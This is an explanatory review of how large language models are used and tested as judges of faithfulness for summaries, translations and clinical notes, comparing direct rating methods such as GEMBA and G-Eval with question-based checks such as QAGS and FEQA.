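# Large language models as judges of summaries, translations and clinical notes: question-based checks compared with direct rating

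## What faithfulness means here, and how a judge is tested

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, now summarise articles, translate documents and draft doctors' consultation notes. In each task the model works from a source, and its output is of little use if it departs from that source. The output therefore has to be checked, increasingly by an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess another text.

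A language model can work as a judge in two main ways. In direct rating, it reads the source and the output and gives the whole output one score or verdict. In a question-based check, a model writes questions about one of the texts, answers them from each text, and treats answers that disagree as a sign of error. Comparing the two methods requires a definition of what they measure and a way to tell a good judge from a bad one.

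### Faithfulness, truth and fluency

Faithfulness is the degree to which an output agrees in content with its source, whether or not the source is true. Take an invented case from a doctor's surgery. The source reads:

> She takes 5 mg of lisinopril daily, since March. She is allergic to penicillin. Her cough began two weeks ago. No fever.

The output, a draft note, reads:

> Takes 50 mg of lisinopril daily since March. Cough for two weeks, no fever.

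Lisinopril treats high blood pressure. The note gives ten times the right dose and leaves out the allergy, but it is fluent and concise, and a reader without the source would have no reason to doubt it. A note can therefore score high on fluency or overall quality even when its faithfulness is low.

A faithful note can still be false. If the patient mistakenly reported taking 5 mg but really takes 10 mg, a note recording 5 mg is faithful but wrong. A statement can also be true but unfaithful. "Cough probably due to lisinopril" is a reasonable medical guess, since the drug often causes a dry cough, but it is unfaithful because nobody in the consultation made that link. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors who checked LLM-drafted notes found 191 sentences without support in the consultation, 20 of which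 concerned causes.

Researchers draw the boundary of faithfulness in different places. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. Paraphrases and inferences from the document do not count. For example, one of their articles, about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London, never gives the year of the election, so a summary that correctly added "2016" contained a hallucination. They report no consensus on whether true additions are acceptable, but lean towards accepting them. Doing so would have made little difference in their data, where over 90% of the additions were false, though the systems they tested predate today's LLMs.

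This definition looks only at what the output contains, so a note that said only "No fever" could satisfy it perfectly. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of evaluation methods for summaries, uses a wider definition that also rules out omitting information. Clinical notes need the wider definition because a missing fact can hurt someone.

### Commission errors and omissions

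A commission error is content in the output that the source does not support. It can alter something in the source, like the 50 mg, or add something new, like the invented cause of the cough. An omission is source content that the output should include but does not, like the allergy. Huidrom and Belz (2023) compared existing schemes for classifying errors in generated text and found virtually complete agreement on a top-level division into omission, addition and substitution. Omissions are difficult to define because what the output should include differs for each kind of output.

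A translation should carry everything in the source. If a French version of the lisinopril source left out the sentence about penicillin, or the one about fever, that would be an error whatever the reader's interests. Commission errors can be just as plain. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the report of a yearly contest among evaluation methods, gives the example of an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" that is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!"

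Summarizing means choosing which facts to keep, so a one-line summary of the same consultation might properly mention only the cough. Whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on how important it is, and readers disagree about that.

Clinical notes fall in between. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology for clinical records, contrasts transcription, which calls for fidelity to the spoken words, with the writing of the record, where someone must judge what can safely be left out. Studies of AI scribes, the software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, have put that judgement in different hands:

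- Asgari and colleagues counted a missing sentence only if it was clinically relevant, and called it major if the loss could change diagnosis or treatment.
- Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked each physician whether the draft lacked anything that he or she would have put in.
- Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, counted any clinical detail that came up in the consultation and was missing from the note.
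- Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether facts established in the transcript survive into the note, and acknowledge that this is stricter than good practice, since a concise note may legitimately drop some.

Omission rates from these studies are therefore not comparable. But two of the studies found that omissions were far more common than other errors and less often serious. In Draper and colleagues' test of seven commercial scribes, doctors rated 5.3% of omissions as serious, compared with 18.8% of invented details and 17.6% of misreported ones. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the serious errors because they made up 83.8% of all errors. Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of unsupported sentences were major errors, compared with 16.7% of omitted ones.

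The two kinds of error can be very similar when a note covers allergies. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a patient's allergy to prawns as "nil known". That is a commission error, because it added a false statement to the record. If the scribe had left the allergy out, as in the lisinopril note, the error would have been an omission. Either error could lead the next doctor to prescribe something that causes the patient the same harm.

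### Why use a language model as the judge

Older automatic measures compare the wording of an output with a human-written reference text. BLEU, from translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures similar overlap but gives more weight to how much of the reference the output recovers. Suppose the reference for the lisinopril case is "Takes 5 mg of lisinopril daily since March. Allergic to penicillin. Cough for two weeks, no fever." The faulty note shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference's 17, which gives a ROUGE-1 score (single words, precision and recall combined) of 0.84. A faithful note could be worded differently, as in "Penicillin allergy. On lisinopril 5 mg once a day from March. Afebrile, cough for a fortnight." This note shares 7 of its 16 words with the reference and scores 0.42, half the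 score of the dangerous note.

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that counting overlapping words gives every word the same weight, although a few words carry most of the meaning. One model-generated summary of the London article in Maynez and colleagues got the candidate's first name, his party and the result wrong, but still scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with 66.7 for an accurate sentence.

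Experts catch what word counts miss, but reading takes time. Asgari and colleagues ran 25 consultations through 18 versions of a note-writing system and recruited 50 doctors to check the resulting 450 notes. Two reviewers checked each of the 12,999 sentences of notes and 49,590 of transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. In ordinary practice, by contrast, the 31 physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in two months and assessed only 356 of them, under 5%. Most did fewer assessments than the organisers had asked for, despite reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

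An LLM judge can read every note and compare the output directly with the source, so nobody has to write a reference first. Malin and colleagues reviewed work on summarisation, question answering and translation and found that an LLM evaluator was commonly the measure that correlated best with human judgement, although how much that correlation shows about the judge's quality is a separate question.

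### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with human scores. Suppose experts score five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 10 and 4. Three correlation coefficients are commonly used to compare such scores, each ranging from −1 to 1.

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Here it is 0.63, because the stray 10 pulls it down. Spearman's *ρ* is the same calculation on ranks, so the 10 counts only as "highest", and the result is 0.9. Kendall's *τ* is the share of output pairs the judge puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Five outputs make ten pairs, and the judge has nine right and one wrong, so *τ* is 0.8. One can also report accuracy at picking the better of two texts, which is 0.9 here, compared with an average of 0.5 for a coin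 flip.

All of these ignore a constant offset. If the judge gives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, every correlation is a perfect 1 although every score is two points too high. A hospital that rejects notes below 4 would reject three on the experts' scores and one on the judge's. The intraclass correlation, in the form that measures absolute agreement, penalises this:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters + leftover error)

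With the numbers above that is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2 + 0), or 0.56.

For labels such as "sound" and "faulty", the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. If experts find 10 faulty notes in 100 and a judge calls all 100 sound, the two agree on 90% of the notes, but kappa is 0. A judge can do well on correlation and less well on kappa. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also made the top tier on kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. It advises reading the two kinds of measure separately because they can differ.

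Any such figure also depends on who supplied the human scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels, three experts and five crowdworkers, who had all rated the same 1,600 news summaries. On consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' and 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the crowdworkers agreed well among themselves (one worker's scores correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.62). The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did, so the two panels were apparently rating different things. The study cannot settle which panel was right or why they diverged, since the experts also had a second round in which they saw each other's scores.

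### Measuring detection of known errors

The other approach uses no human scores. Researchers insert a known error into a correct output and check whether the judge detects it. They have to prepare the correct version carefully, because clinicians' reference notes also contain errors.

Paired discrimination is the share of such pairs in which the judge scores the faulty text below its corrected version, with ties counting as half. If a judge sees five pairs, gets three in the right order, ties one and gets one backwards, its paired discrimination is (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. Chance is 0.5, and a judge that gives every text an 8 also scores exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Fox and colleagues treat the measure as an upper limit on what a judge can do, because in real use there is no corrected version, and the judge must either flag a single note or let it pass.

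When a judge is used to flag faulty outputs, the figures that matter are the detection rate, which is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs it flags. Neither means much alone. Suppose a judge flags 40% of faulty notes and 30% of sound ones. In a clinic where one note in ten is faulty, it would flag 310 of every 1,000 notes, but only 40 of those would be faulty, and few doctors would keep reading the flags.

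A stricter judge catches more faulty outputs but also flags more sound ones, so a fair comparison fixes one of the two rates. For example, testers can set the threshold so that the judge flags at most 10% of sound notes, then report the share of faulty notes it catches. A judge that catches 12% is barely better than random flagging. Fox and colleagues call detection usable only if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance while false alarms stay at 10% or below. Two summary figures are also common. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate with the share of sound outputs that pass, here (40 + 70) / 2, or 55%. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the judge rates a random faulty output worse than a random sound one, and 0.5 is chance.

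### Good rankings and poor verdicts

A judge that is excellent for comparing two systems, as developers often want to do, can be nearly useless to a doctor who wants to know whether a particular note is safe. Suppose every output of system A deserves 80 points, every output of system B deserves 75, and the judge's scores carry a random error with a standard deviation of 20. Given one output from each system, the judge scores A's higher about 57% of the time. When the scores are averaged over 400 outputs from each system, the errors largely cancel, and A comes out ahead more than 99.9% of the time.

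Something similar happened in the WMT25 contest, where Lavie and colleagues tested methods on 14 language pairs. GPT-4.1 ranked first at comparing whole translation systems but eighteenth at comparing translations of a single passage. Claude 4 ranked second and thirty-first on the same two tasks. BLEU and chrF, a similar measure based on letter sequences, did better than both on single passages, which surprised the organisers, who could not fully explain it. This result does not show that word overlap is a good test of faithfulness, because the human scores were for overall quality and the overlap measures had a professional translation to compare with, which the LLM judges lacked.

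Random error is not the only problem. In Narayanan's data, the identity of the system that wrote a summary accounted for about 40% of the variance in the largest judge's scores, compared with 27% in the experts' scores. Some of that judge's agreement with the experts probably came from distinguishing good systems from bad ones, which is little help in detecting a bad summary from a good system.

Taking a vote among several judges is not enough either. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority of a six-judge panel was wrong on 19% of items in a test of spotting hallucinations, and that the majority of a 17-judge panel was wrong on 34% of comparisons between chatbot answers. Models with similar training can be wrong for the same reason, and a vote does not correct an error that all the judges share.

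## Direct rating: asking a model for a score

Direct rating takes a single request. The prompt holds the source, the output, a criterion such as faithfulness and a scale, and the judge replies with a score. For the lisinopril note, the prompt might begin:

> Here are a consultation and a draft note. How faithful is the note to the consultation? Answer with a number from 1 (seriously unfaithful) to 5 (completely faithful).

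A direct rating prompt contains a request for a score, followed by the two texts. Many designers add a definition of faithfulness, criteria for each score, or worked examples. Some also ask the model to write out its reasoning before giving the score.

### From a reply to a number

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced GEMBA, one of the earliest direct-rating designs, which uses OpenAI's GPT models to judge translations. With its main prompt, the model receives the source sentence and the translation, with or without a human reference translation, and gives a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). Because the scale covers grammar as well as meaning, a GEMBA score does not measure faithfulness alone.

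A program then has to extract a number from the reply. If the judge adds an explanation, the program takes the first number. If there is no valid score, it asks again with more randomness until it gets one. When Kocmi and Federmann asked for one to five stars instead, the replies included "2", "two", "two stars" and a pair of star symbols. Invalid replies were rare with most of their prompts, but weaker models can fail often. *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (Cui, 2025) cites an earlier test in which Llama-2-13B, a small open model, gave no score for 461 of 867 translations from Romanian.

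Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA on translations from 54 systems and human translators, in three language pairs, for which professionals had marked the errors. To rate a system, they averaged its scores over all passages. Without a reference translation, GPT-4 put 87.6% of system pairs in the same order as the professionals, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier measure and 70.8% for BLEU, both of which used a reference. On single passages, it did slightly worse than the best earlier measures. GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 model gave no meaningful scores.

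### Weighting the possible scores

G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, designed for summaries and dialogue, adds two things to the basic request. It has the model write its own evaluation steps, and it uses more of the model's output than the one score. It works as follows:

1. The designer describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5.
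2. The model turns this into a list of steps. For coherence, the steps were to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
3. The judge receives the description, the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank for the score.
4. A program averages the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.

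The last step is possible because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Plain rating keeps only the token that the model writes. G-Eval uses the probability *p(s)* of each possible score *s*:

score = Σ *p(s)* × *s*

Suppose a judge reads the lisinopril note and puts a probability of 0.1 on a score of 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5. The probability-weighted score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. A doctor who sees 4.2 out of 5 learns nothing about the tenfold dose or the missing allergy.

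The weighting is more useful for comparing texts. Suppose the corrected note gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 for the same three scores. Its most likely score is also 4, so plain rating would produce a tie, but its weighted score of 4.35 is higher than the original's. A clinic that accepted every note above 4 would still accept both. Averaging can also hide the chance of a very low score. A judge that put 0.8 on a score of 5 and 0.2 on a score of 1 would also produce 4.2, although that 0.2 might be a good reason to read the note again.

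GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at the time, so Liu and colleagues requested each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead. For the lisinopril note, that might give two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s. With so few samples, the average would have a standard error of about 0.13, nearly as large as the gap between the faulty note and the corrected one. More samples would reduce this random variation, but the average would settle at 4.2 because repetition cannot correct for a model that consistently overlooks the dose.

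Some probability can also fall on tokens that are not scores. If a tenth of it did, the sum for the lisinopril note would drop from 4.2 to 3.78. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of G-Eval that divides by the total probability of the allowed scores, which brings the result back to 4.2. Researchers also use weighted scores outside summarisation. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies them, on a scale of 0 to 100, to judge whether chatbot answers are harmful.

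Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of G-Eval contributed, using SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. With GPT-4, the full method's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings across four criteria, and 0.507 on consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness. Without the weighting, the figures were 0.502 and 0.501; without the generated steps, 0.500 and 0.493. Both additions therefore improved GPT-4's agreement with the human ratings only slightly, though weighting raised the average for the weaker GPT-3.5 from 0.346 to 0.401.

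### Verdicts and annotated examples

A judge can also give a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, so the user doesn't have to choose a threshold. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested verdict prompts on four collections of summaries with human labels. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from supplied documents.) The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt that asks for reasoning first, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Checking each summary claim by claim lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.0%, but raised that of the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B from about 58% to 67.8%.

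FaithBench was the hardest of the four collections. It contains ten LLMs' summaries of 75 articles, which were chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed on them. No judge scored above 68.8% on FaithBench, while GPT-4o with its best prompt scored between 80% and 85% on the other three collections.

To improve on this, Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which shows the judge how people have assessed other summaries of the same article. When it assesses one FaithBench summary, the prompt includes the other nine with their hallucinated passages marked. Each marked passage comes with a label and the relevant parts of the article. "Unwanted" means that the passage contradicts the article or has no support, "benign" means that it is absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" covers unclear cases.

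The examples raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, from 68.8% to 84.0%, and that of GPT-4o from 65.9% to 79.5%. Llama-3.1 8B did not improve, and a vote among several models did no better than o3-mini alone. The 84.0% figure covers only summaries that people had labelled either unwanted or fully consistent. Among these, o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 faulty summaries and 27 of 203 sound ones, a detection rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. If the same rates held in a clinic where one note in ten is faulty, about 40% of the flagged notes would be faulty. That is far better than the 13% for the hypothetical judge described earlier, but most flags would still be false alarms.

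A clinic could not use FaithJudge in this form, however, because every consultation is new and nobody has annotated nine other notes about it. The method suits leaderboards, where many models summarise the same fixed set of articles and the human annotations can be reused. Some of the gain may also depend on using the same articles, since different models can make the same mistake about an article, and the judge then only has to recognise it. FaithJudge also does not address omissions. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system could avoid hallucinations by copying the article.

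### Scores that bunch together

Judges asked for a score from 0 to 100 mostly use a few values. In Kocmi and Federmann's test without a reference translation, 60.6% of GPT-4's scores were 95, 14.1% were 100 and 13.0% were 90. Describing intermediate levels of the scale in the prompt lowered the share of 95s to 49.4% but raised the share of 100s to 22.8%. Liu and colleagues found that one score also often dominated on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the judge returned whole numbers even when asked for decimals.

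Some of this bunching is legitimate, because many of the translations were good. It also does little harm to system rankings, since a better system can still earn a high score more often, but it matters for single texts. Two scores drawn independently from GPT-4's distribution would tie about 41% of the time. A judge with that many ties could not reach a paired discrimination above about 0.80, even if it ordered every other pair correctly.

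Weighting scores by probability breaks ties, but the G-Eval results show that it adds little agreement with people, at least for GPT-4. Cui argues that language models learn to write text and should not have to produce scores. In Cui's method, the model translates the source itself, and a second, smaller model compares that translation with the one being judged, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence.

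Cui compared the method with published results for direct scoring, using five small open models and five languages translated into English. The method had the higher Spearman correlation in 20 of 25 cases. But five of those 20 came from comparing Llama-3-8B with the older Llama-2-13B, which had often failed to return a score. Without that comparison, the method had the higher correlation in 15 of 20 cases, and for two of the remaining four models the result depended heavily on the language. With OpenChat 3.5, for example, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.15 for Sinhala but rose from 0.47 to 0.66 for Romanian.

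In a second experiment, Cui compared the method with established measures on four language pairs and reported that it did better on three. No method, old or new, had a correlation above 0.05 with the human scores, so the differences mean very little. COMETKiwi, one of the established measures, had reached Kendall's *τ* of 0.29 to 0.36 in Kocmi and Federmann's tests on other language pairs, which suggests a problem with Cui's data or set-up. The method may also be unreliable for faithfulness in particular, because sentences such as "She takes 5 mg" and "She takes 50 mg" are worded almost identically and may well have nearly the same embeddings.

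Kocmi and Federmann's later design, *GEMBA-MQM*, has GPT-4 mark the errors in a translation instead of choosing a score.

### Sensitivity to the instructions

Small changes in a prompt can affect how well a judge works. Kocmi and Federmann tried four ways of asking for a rating. The table shows how often two of their judges, given no reference translation, agreed with the professionals on which of two systems was better.

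| What the prompt asks for | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 100 | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| A score from 0 to 100, with intermediate levels described | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| One to five stars | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| One of five quality labels | 62.0% | 91.2% |

Asking for a label was the best choice for GPT-4 and by far the worst for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the result was not much better than a coin flip. A prompt that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another. Cui cites two 2024 studies of translation judges that disagree on whether including the source helps. One found that it lowered agreement with people, and the other found that it raised it. If a judge does worse when given the source, its scores probably don't measure faithfulness.

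Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested whether more detailed instructions improve a judge's ratings, using eight datasets with human ratings for 34 criteria. They compared a prompt that asked only about quality in general, one that named the criterion, and one with a full rubric, which defined the criterion and described what earns each score. Naming the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's average Pearson correlation with the human ratings from 0.414 to 0.468, but the full rubric raised it only to 0.469. The rubric did help two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, but it lowered Phi-3 Medium's correlation from 0.367 to 0.334.

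These averages cover criteria as different as fluency and surprise, and a definition may matter more for faithfulness. When Liu and colleagues removed the description from G-Eval's prompt, the correlation on consistency fell from 0.507 to 0.421, a larger drop than for fluency or coherence. This is plausible because, without a description, "consistency" could easily mean that a summary does not contradict itself. Physicians can also write a rubric for a particular kind of note, which is a much more specific instruction than any of these. But rubrics may bring problems too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports position bias in judges that use them, meaning that an item's place in the prompt affects the judgement.

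Murugadoss and colleagues also tried giving no instructions. They scored each text by its perplexity, which is low when the text is easy for a model to predict. On SummEval, perplexity had a correlation of 0.408 with the human ratings, averaged over the judges, compared with 0.376 for prompting with a full rubric. A judge could therefore agree fairly well with people on summaries just by favouring predictable text. This is a serious concern for faithfulness, because a wrong dose, as in "Takes 50 mg of lisinopril daily", reads just as smoothly as the correct one.

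### Comparing two texts side by side

A judge can read two texts and choose the better one instead of scoring a single text. This avoids bunched scores because the judge has to look for differences, but the differences it finds may be irrelevant.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how writing style affects the judgments of four open models, two small and two large. Each judge first chose between pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, with instructions to keep the content the same, including any mistakes. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' choices between two answers. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, it reversed the order in only 9% of cases.

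For a second dataset, Tripathi and colleagues prepared pairs of answers that followed all the formatting instructions in a request equally well, and asked the judges to consider only those instructions. The judges could declare a tie, but did so for at most 7.3% of pairs. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

Tripathi and colleagues therefore recommend separate scoring for tasks where correctness matters. Another of their tests suggests that its stability is not just a result of scores bunching together and hardly moving. They took answers that broke one, two or all three of the instructions and made them more assertive. The two large judges still ranked the correct answer higher about as often as before when they scored answers separately, but their accuracy in direct comparisons fell sharply, especially when the weaker answer had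 broken only one or two instructions. These tests concerned formatting and general quality, so they show that tone can distract a judge but don't measure how often it does so in judgments of faithfulness. The researchers also left out GPT models, partly because the order of the two answers strongly influenced those models' judgments.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) also found that side-by-side comparison strengthens the judge's preference for long and authoritative answers. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them.

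Comparing two answers directly can be a better guide to accuracy than scoring each one separately, at least for people. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024) found that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with preferences from direct comparison 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. The human annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers. But a doctor checking a draft note usually has only one draft, so direct comparison is mainly a tool for developers choosing between systems.

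### Preference for a model's own text

An LLM judge often scores text written by the same model or a closely related one. Liu and colleagues noticed early on that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave higher average scores to GPT-3.5's summaries than to summaries by professional writers, even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries. They treated the result as preliminary because the human judges hardly agreed with one another.

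High scores for its own text do not prove that a judge is biased, since the text may really be better. A low score from people does not prove it either, since the judge may be lenient towards everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these possibilities with a regression. Leaving aside a term for the criterion and random error, their model is:

judge's score = judge's baseline + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge wrote the text) + *λ* (if a relative of the judge wrote it)

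Here *β* measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, *γ* is the bonus for its own text, and *λ* is the bonus for text from the same family, such as one GPT model judging another. In their illustration, the baseline is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's text and another model's, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

To estimate the real values, they collected 5,364 answers and summaries from nine models and had three people rate each on six criteria, including faithfulness. They then used the same nine models as judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured text from other models in the same family. Older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own text, and Llama 3 8B rated its own more harshly, particularly on faithfulness. For most models,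 the preference was weaker for summaries than for answers to open questions.

The effect was small, roughly 0.02 on a scale where most judges' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A difference of that size would rarely decide whether a single note passes, but it could easily reverse the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were only about 0.02 apart. The estimates also depend on human ratings that did not always agree well. All nine judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the preference in current models is unclear.

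Where human ratings are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using them to estimate the bonus and subtracting it from later scores, as long as the new texts resemble the old ones. Where there are no human ratings, they suggest a panel of judges from different model families. Both remedies follow sensibly from the regression, but the study mainly measures the bias and does not show that corrected scores lead to better decisions about single texts. A mixed panel also does not remove errors that all its members share. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of self-preference when they compared three judges under FaithJudge. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted slightly fewer hallucinations in o3-mini's output than in its own, while the other two judges ranked Gemini first. Giving a judge annotated errors to look for may reduce self-preference, but three judges are too few to establish that.

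### Which weaknesses a question-based check would share

A question-based check also uses language models, so it shares some of these problems. It should be at least as sensitive to instructions as direct rating, because it needs one prompt for writing the questions, another for answering them and often a third for comparing the answers, and a poor prompt at any stage can spoil the result.

Scores from a question-based check can bunch as well. If the score is the share of answers that agree, a check with five questions has only six possible results, and most sound outputs will get the highest one. But a low score comes with a reason. For example, the answer to "What dose of lisinopril does she take?" might be 5 mg in the consultation and 50 mg in the note. A doctor can act on that disagreement, but can't tell from a rating of 4.2 out of 5 what needs correcting.

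Tone should matter less, because an assertive style does not change the dose. Self-preference in its usual form should also matter less, because the model gives no overall grade to inflate. But a related problem remains when the same model writes and checks the note. If it misunderstood the patient while drafting, it may misunderstand the same words when it answers a question about the consultation, and the two wrong answers will then agree.

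## Question-based checks: generating, answering and comparing

The errors that a question-based check can find depend mostly on which text its questions come from.

### The steps

Designs differ, but most follow the same order. Suppose the questions come from the draft note about lisinopril.

1. A program picks phrases from the note that could serve as answers, such as "50 mg", "March" and "two weeks".
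2. A model receives the note and one of these phrases, and writes a question that the phrase answers. For "50 mg", it might write "What dose of lisinopril does she take?"
3. A model answers each question from the note itself, and the program discards any question that does not lead back to the expected phrase. "What does she take?" would probably go, because the natural answer is "lisinopril".
4. The model answers the remaining questions from the consultation. For the dose it finds "5 mg". For other questions it may report that there is no answer.
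5. The program compares the two answers to each question and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1.
6. It averages the similarities over all *n* questions:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ sim(answer from source, answer from output)

The third step matters because a badly written question can produce a disagreement even when the note is perfect. The average weights all questions equally, so a wrong dose lowers it no more than a wrong month does.

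### Questions from the output and questions from the source

Output-derived questions test what the output asserts, so they can find commission errors but cannot cover facts that the output leaves out. Source-derived questions test what the output kept from the source, so they can also reveal omissions. The table shows five questions about the lisinopril case.

| Question | Answer from the consultation | Answer from the note | Same answer? |
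|---|---|---|---|
| What dose of lisinopril does she take? | 5 mg | 50 mg | No |
| Since when has she taken it? | March | March | Yes |
| How long has she had a cough? | Two weeks | Two weeks | Yes |
| Does she have a fever? | No | No | Yes |
| What is she allergic to? | Penicillin | No answer | No |

A model that reads only the note can write the first four questions, but nothing in the note would prompt the fifth. Three of the four answers agree, so the score is 3/4. Correcting the dose would raise the score to 1, although the note would still not mention the allergy.

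A model that reads the consultation can write all five questions. The note contains an answer, right or wrong, to four of them, so it scores 4/5 if any answer counts, but only 3/5 if the answers must also match those from the consultation. Counting any answer measures only omissions, so correcting the dose would leave the score at 4/5. Requiring a match catches both the omission and the wrong dose. Neither method would catch a pure addition such as "cough probably due to lisinopril", because nothing in the consultation would prompt a question about the cause.

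Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, a method for summaries of long documents, report a separate score for each direction. Coverage uses source-derived questions and accepts any answer:

coverage = questions that the summary can answer / all source-derived questions

Consistency uses output-derived questions. If *s* is the similarity of the two answers to a question and *τ* is a threshold, then:

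consistency = (1/*n*) × Σ *s*, where *s* counts as 0 unless it is above *τ*

With *τ* set to 0.6, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum and a pair at 0.5 adds nothing. The lisinopril note would have a coverage of 0.80 and a consistency of 0.75, as long as the two doses receive a similarity of 0.6 or below. The method also returns the unanswered questions and the mismatched answers, here the allergy and the two doses, which a model can use to revise the summary.

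### From QAGS to QAFactEval

Two early versions of the pipeline appeared in 2020, when each step still needed its own trained model. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS. One model writes 100 candidate questions from the summary, and a program filters them and keeps the 20 most probable. A second model then answers each question twice, once by copying a phrase from the article and once by copying a phrase from the summary.

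In one example, an article about a rugby match reports that Joel Moon scored his first try of the season and Ryan Hall was sent to the sin-bin for the first time. The summary credited the try to Kevin Sinfield and described Hall as "sent to Leeds Rhino". Asked who scored their first try of the season, the model answered "Joel Moon" from the article and "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary. Asked who was sent to Leeds Rhino, it found "Ryan Hall" in the summary and no answer in the article. Only the third question, about a run of six matches, got the same answer from both texts, so the summary scored 1/3.

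On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with crowdworkers' ratings of factual consistency. The best older measure, a version of BLEU that counts single words, reached 0.30. With five questions instead of 20, the QAGS correlation was 0.42, and with 50 it was 0.58. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which reuse less of the article's wording, QAGS reached only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-1.

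*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) simplified the pipeline by hiding a phrase in a summary sentence and treating that phrase as the summary's answer, so the question-answering model has to read only the source. Its question-generation model was trained on pairs of statements and questions, such as "Sally was born in 1958" and "When was Sally born?" FEQA's correlation with human ratings was 0.32 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.26 on BBC summaries, where no word-overlap measure had a significant correlation.

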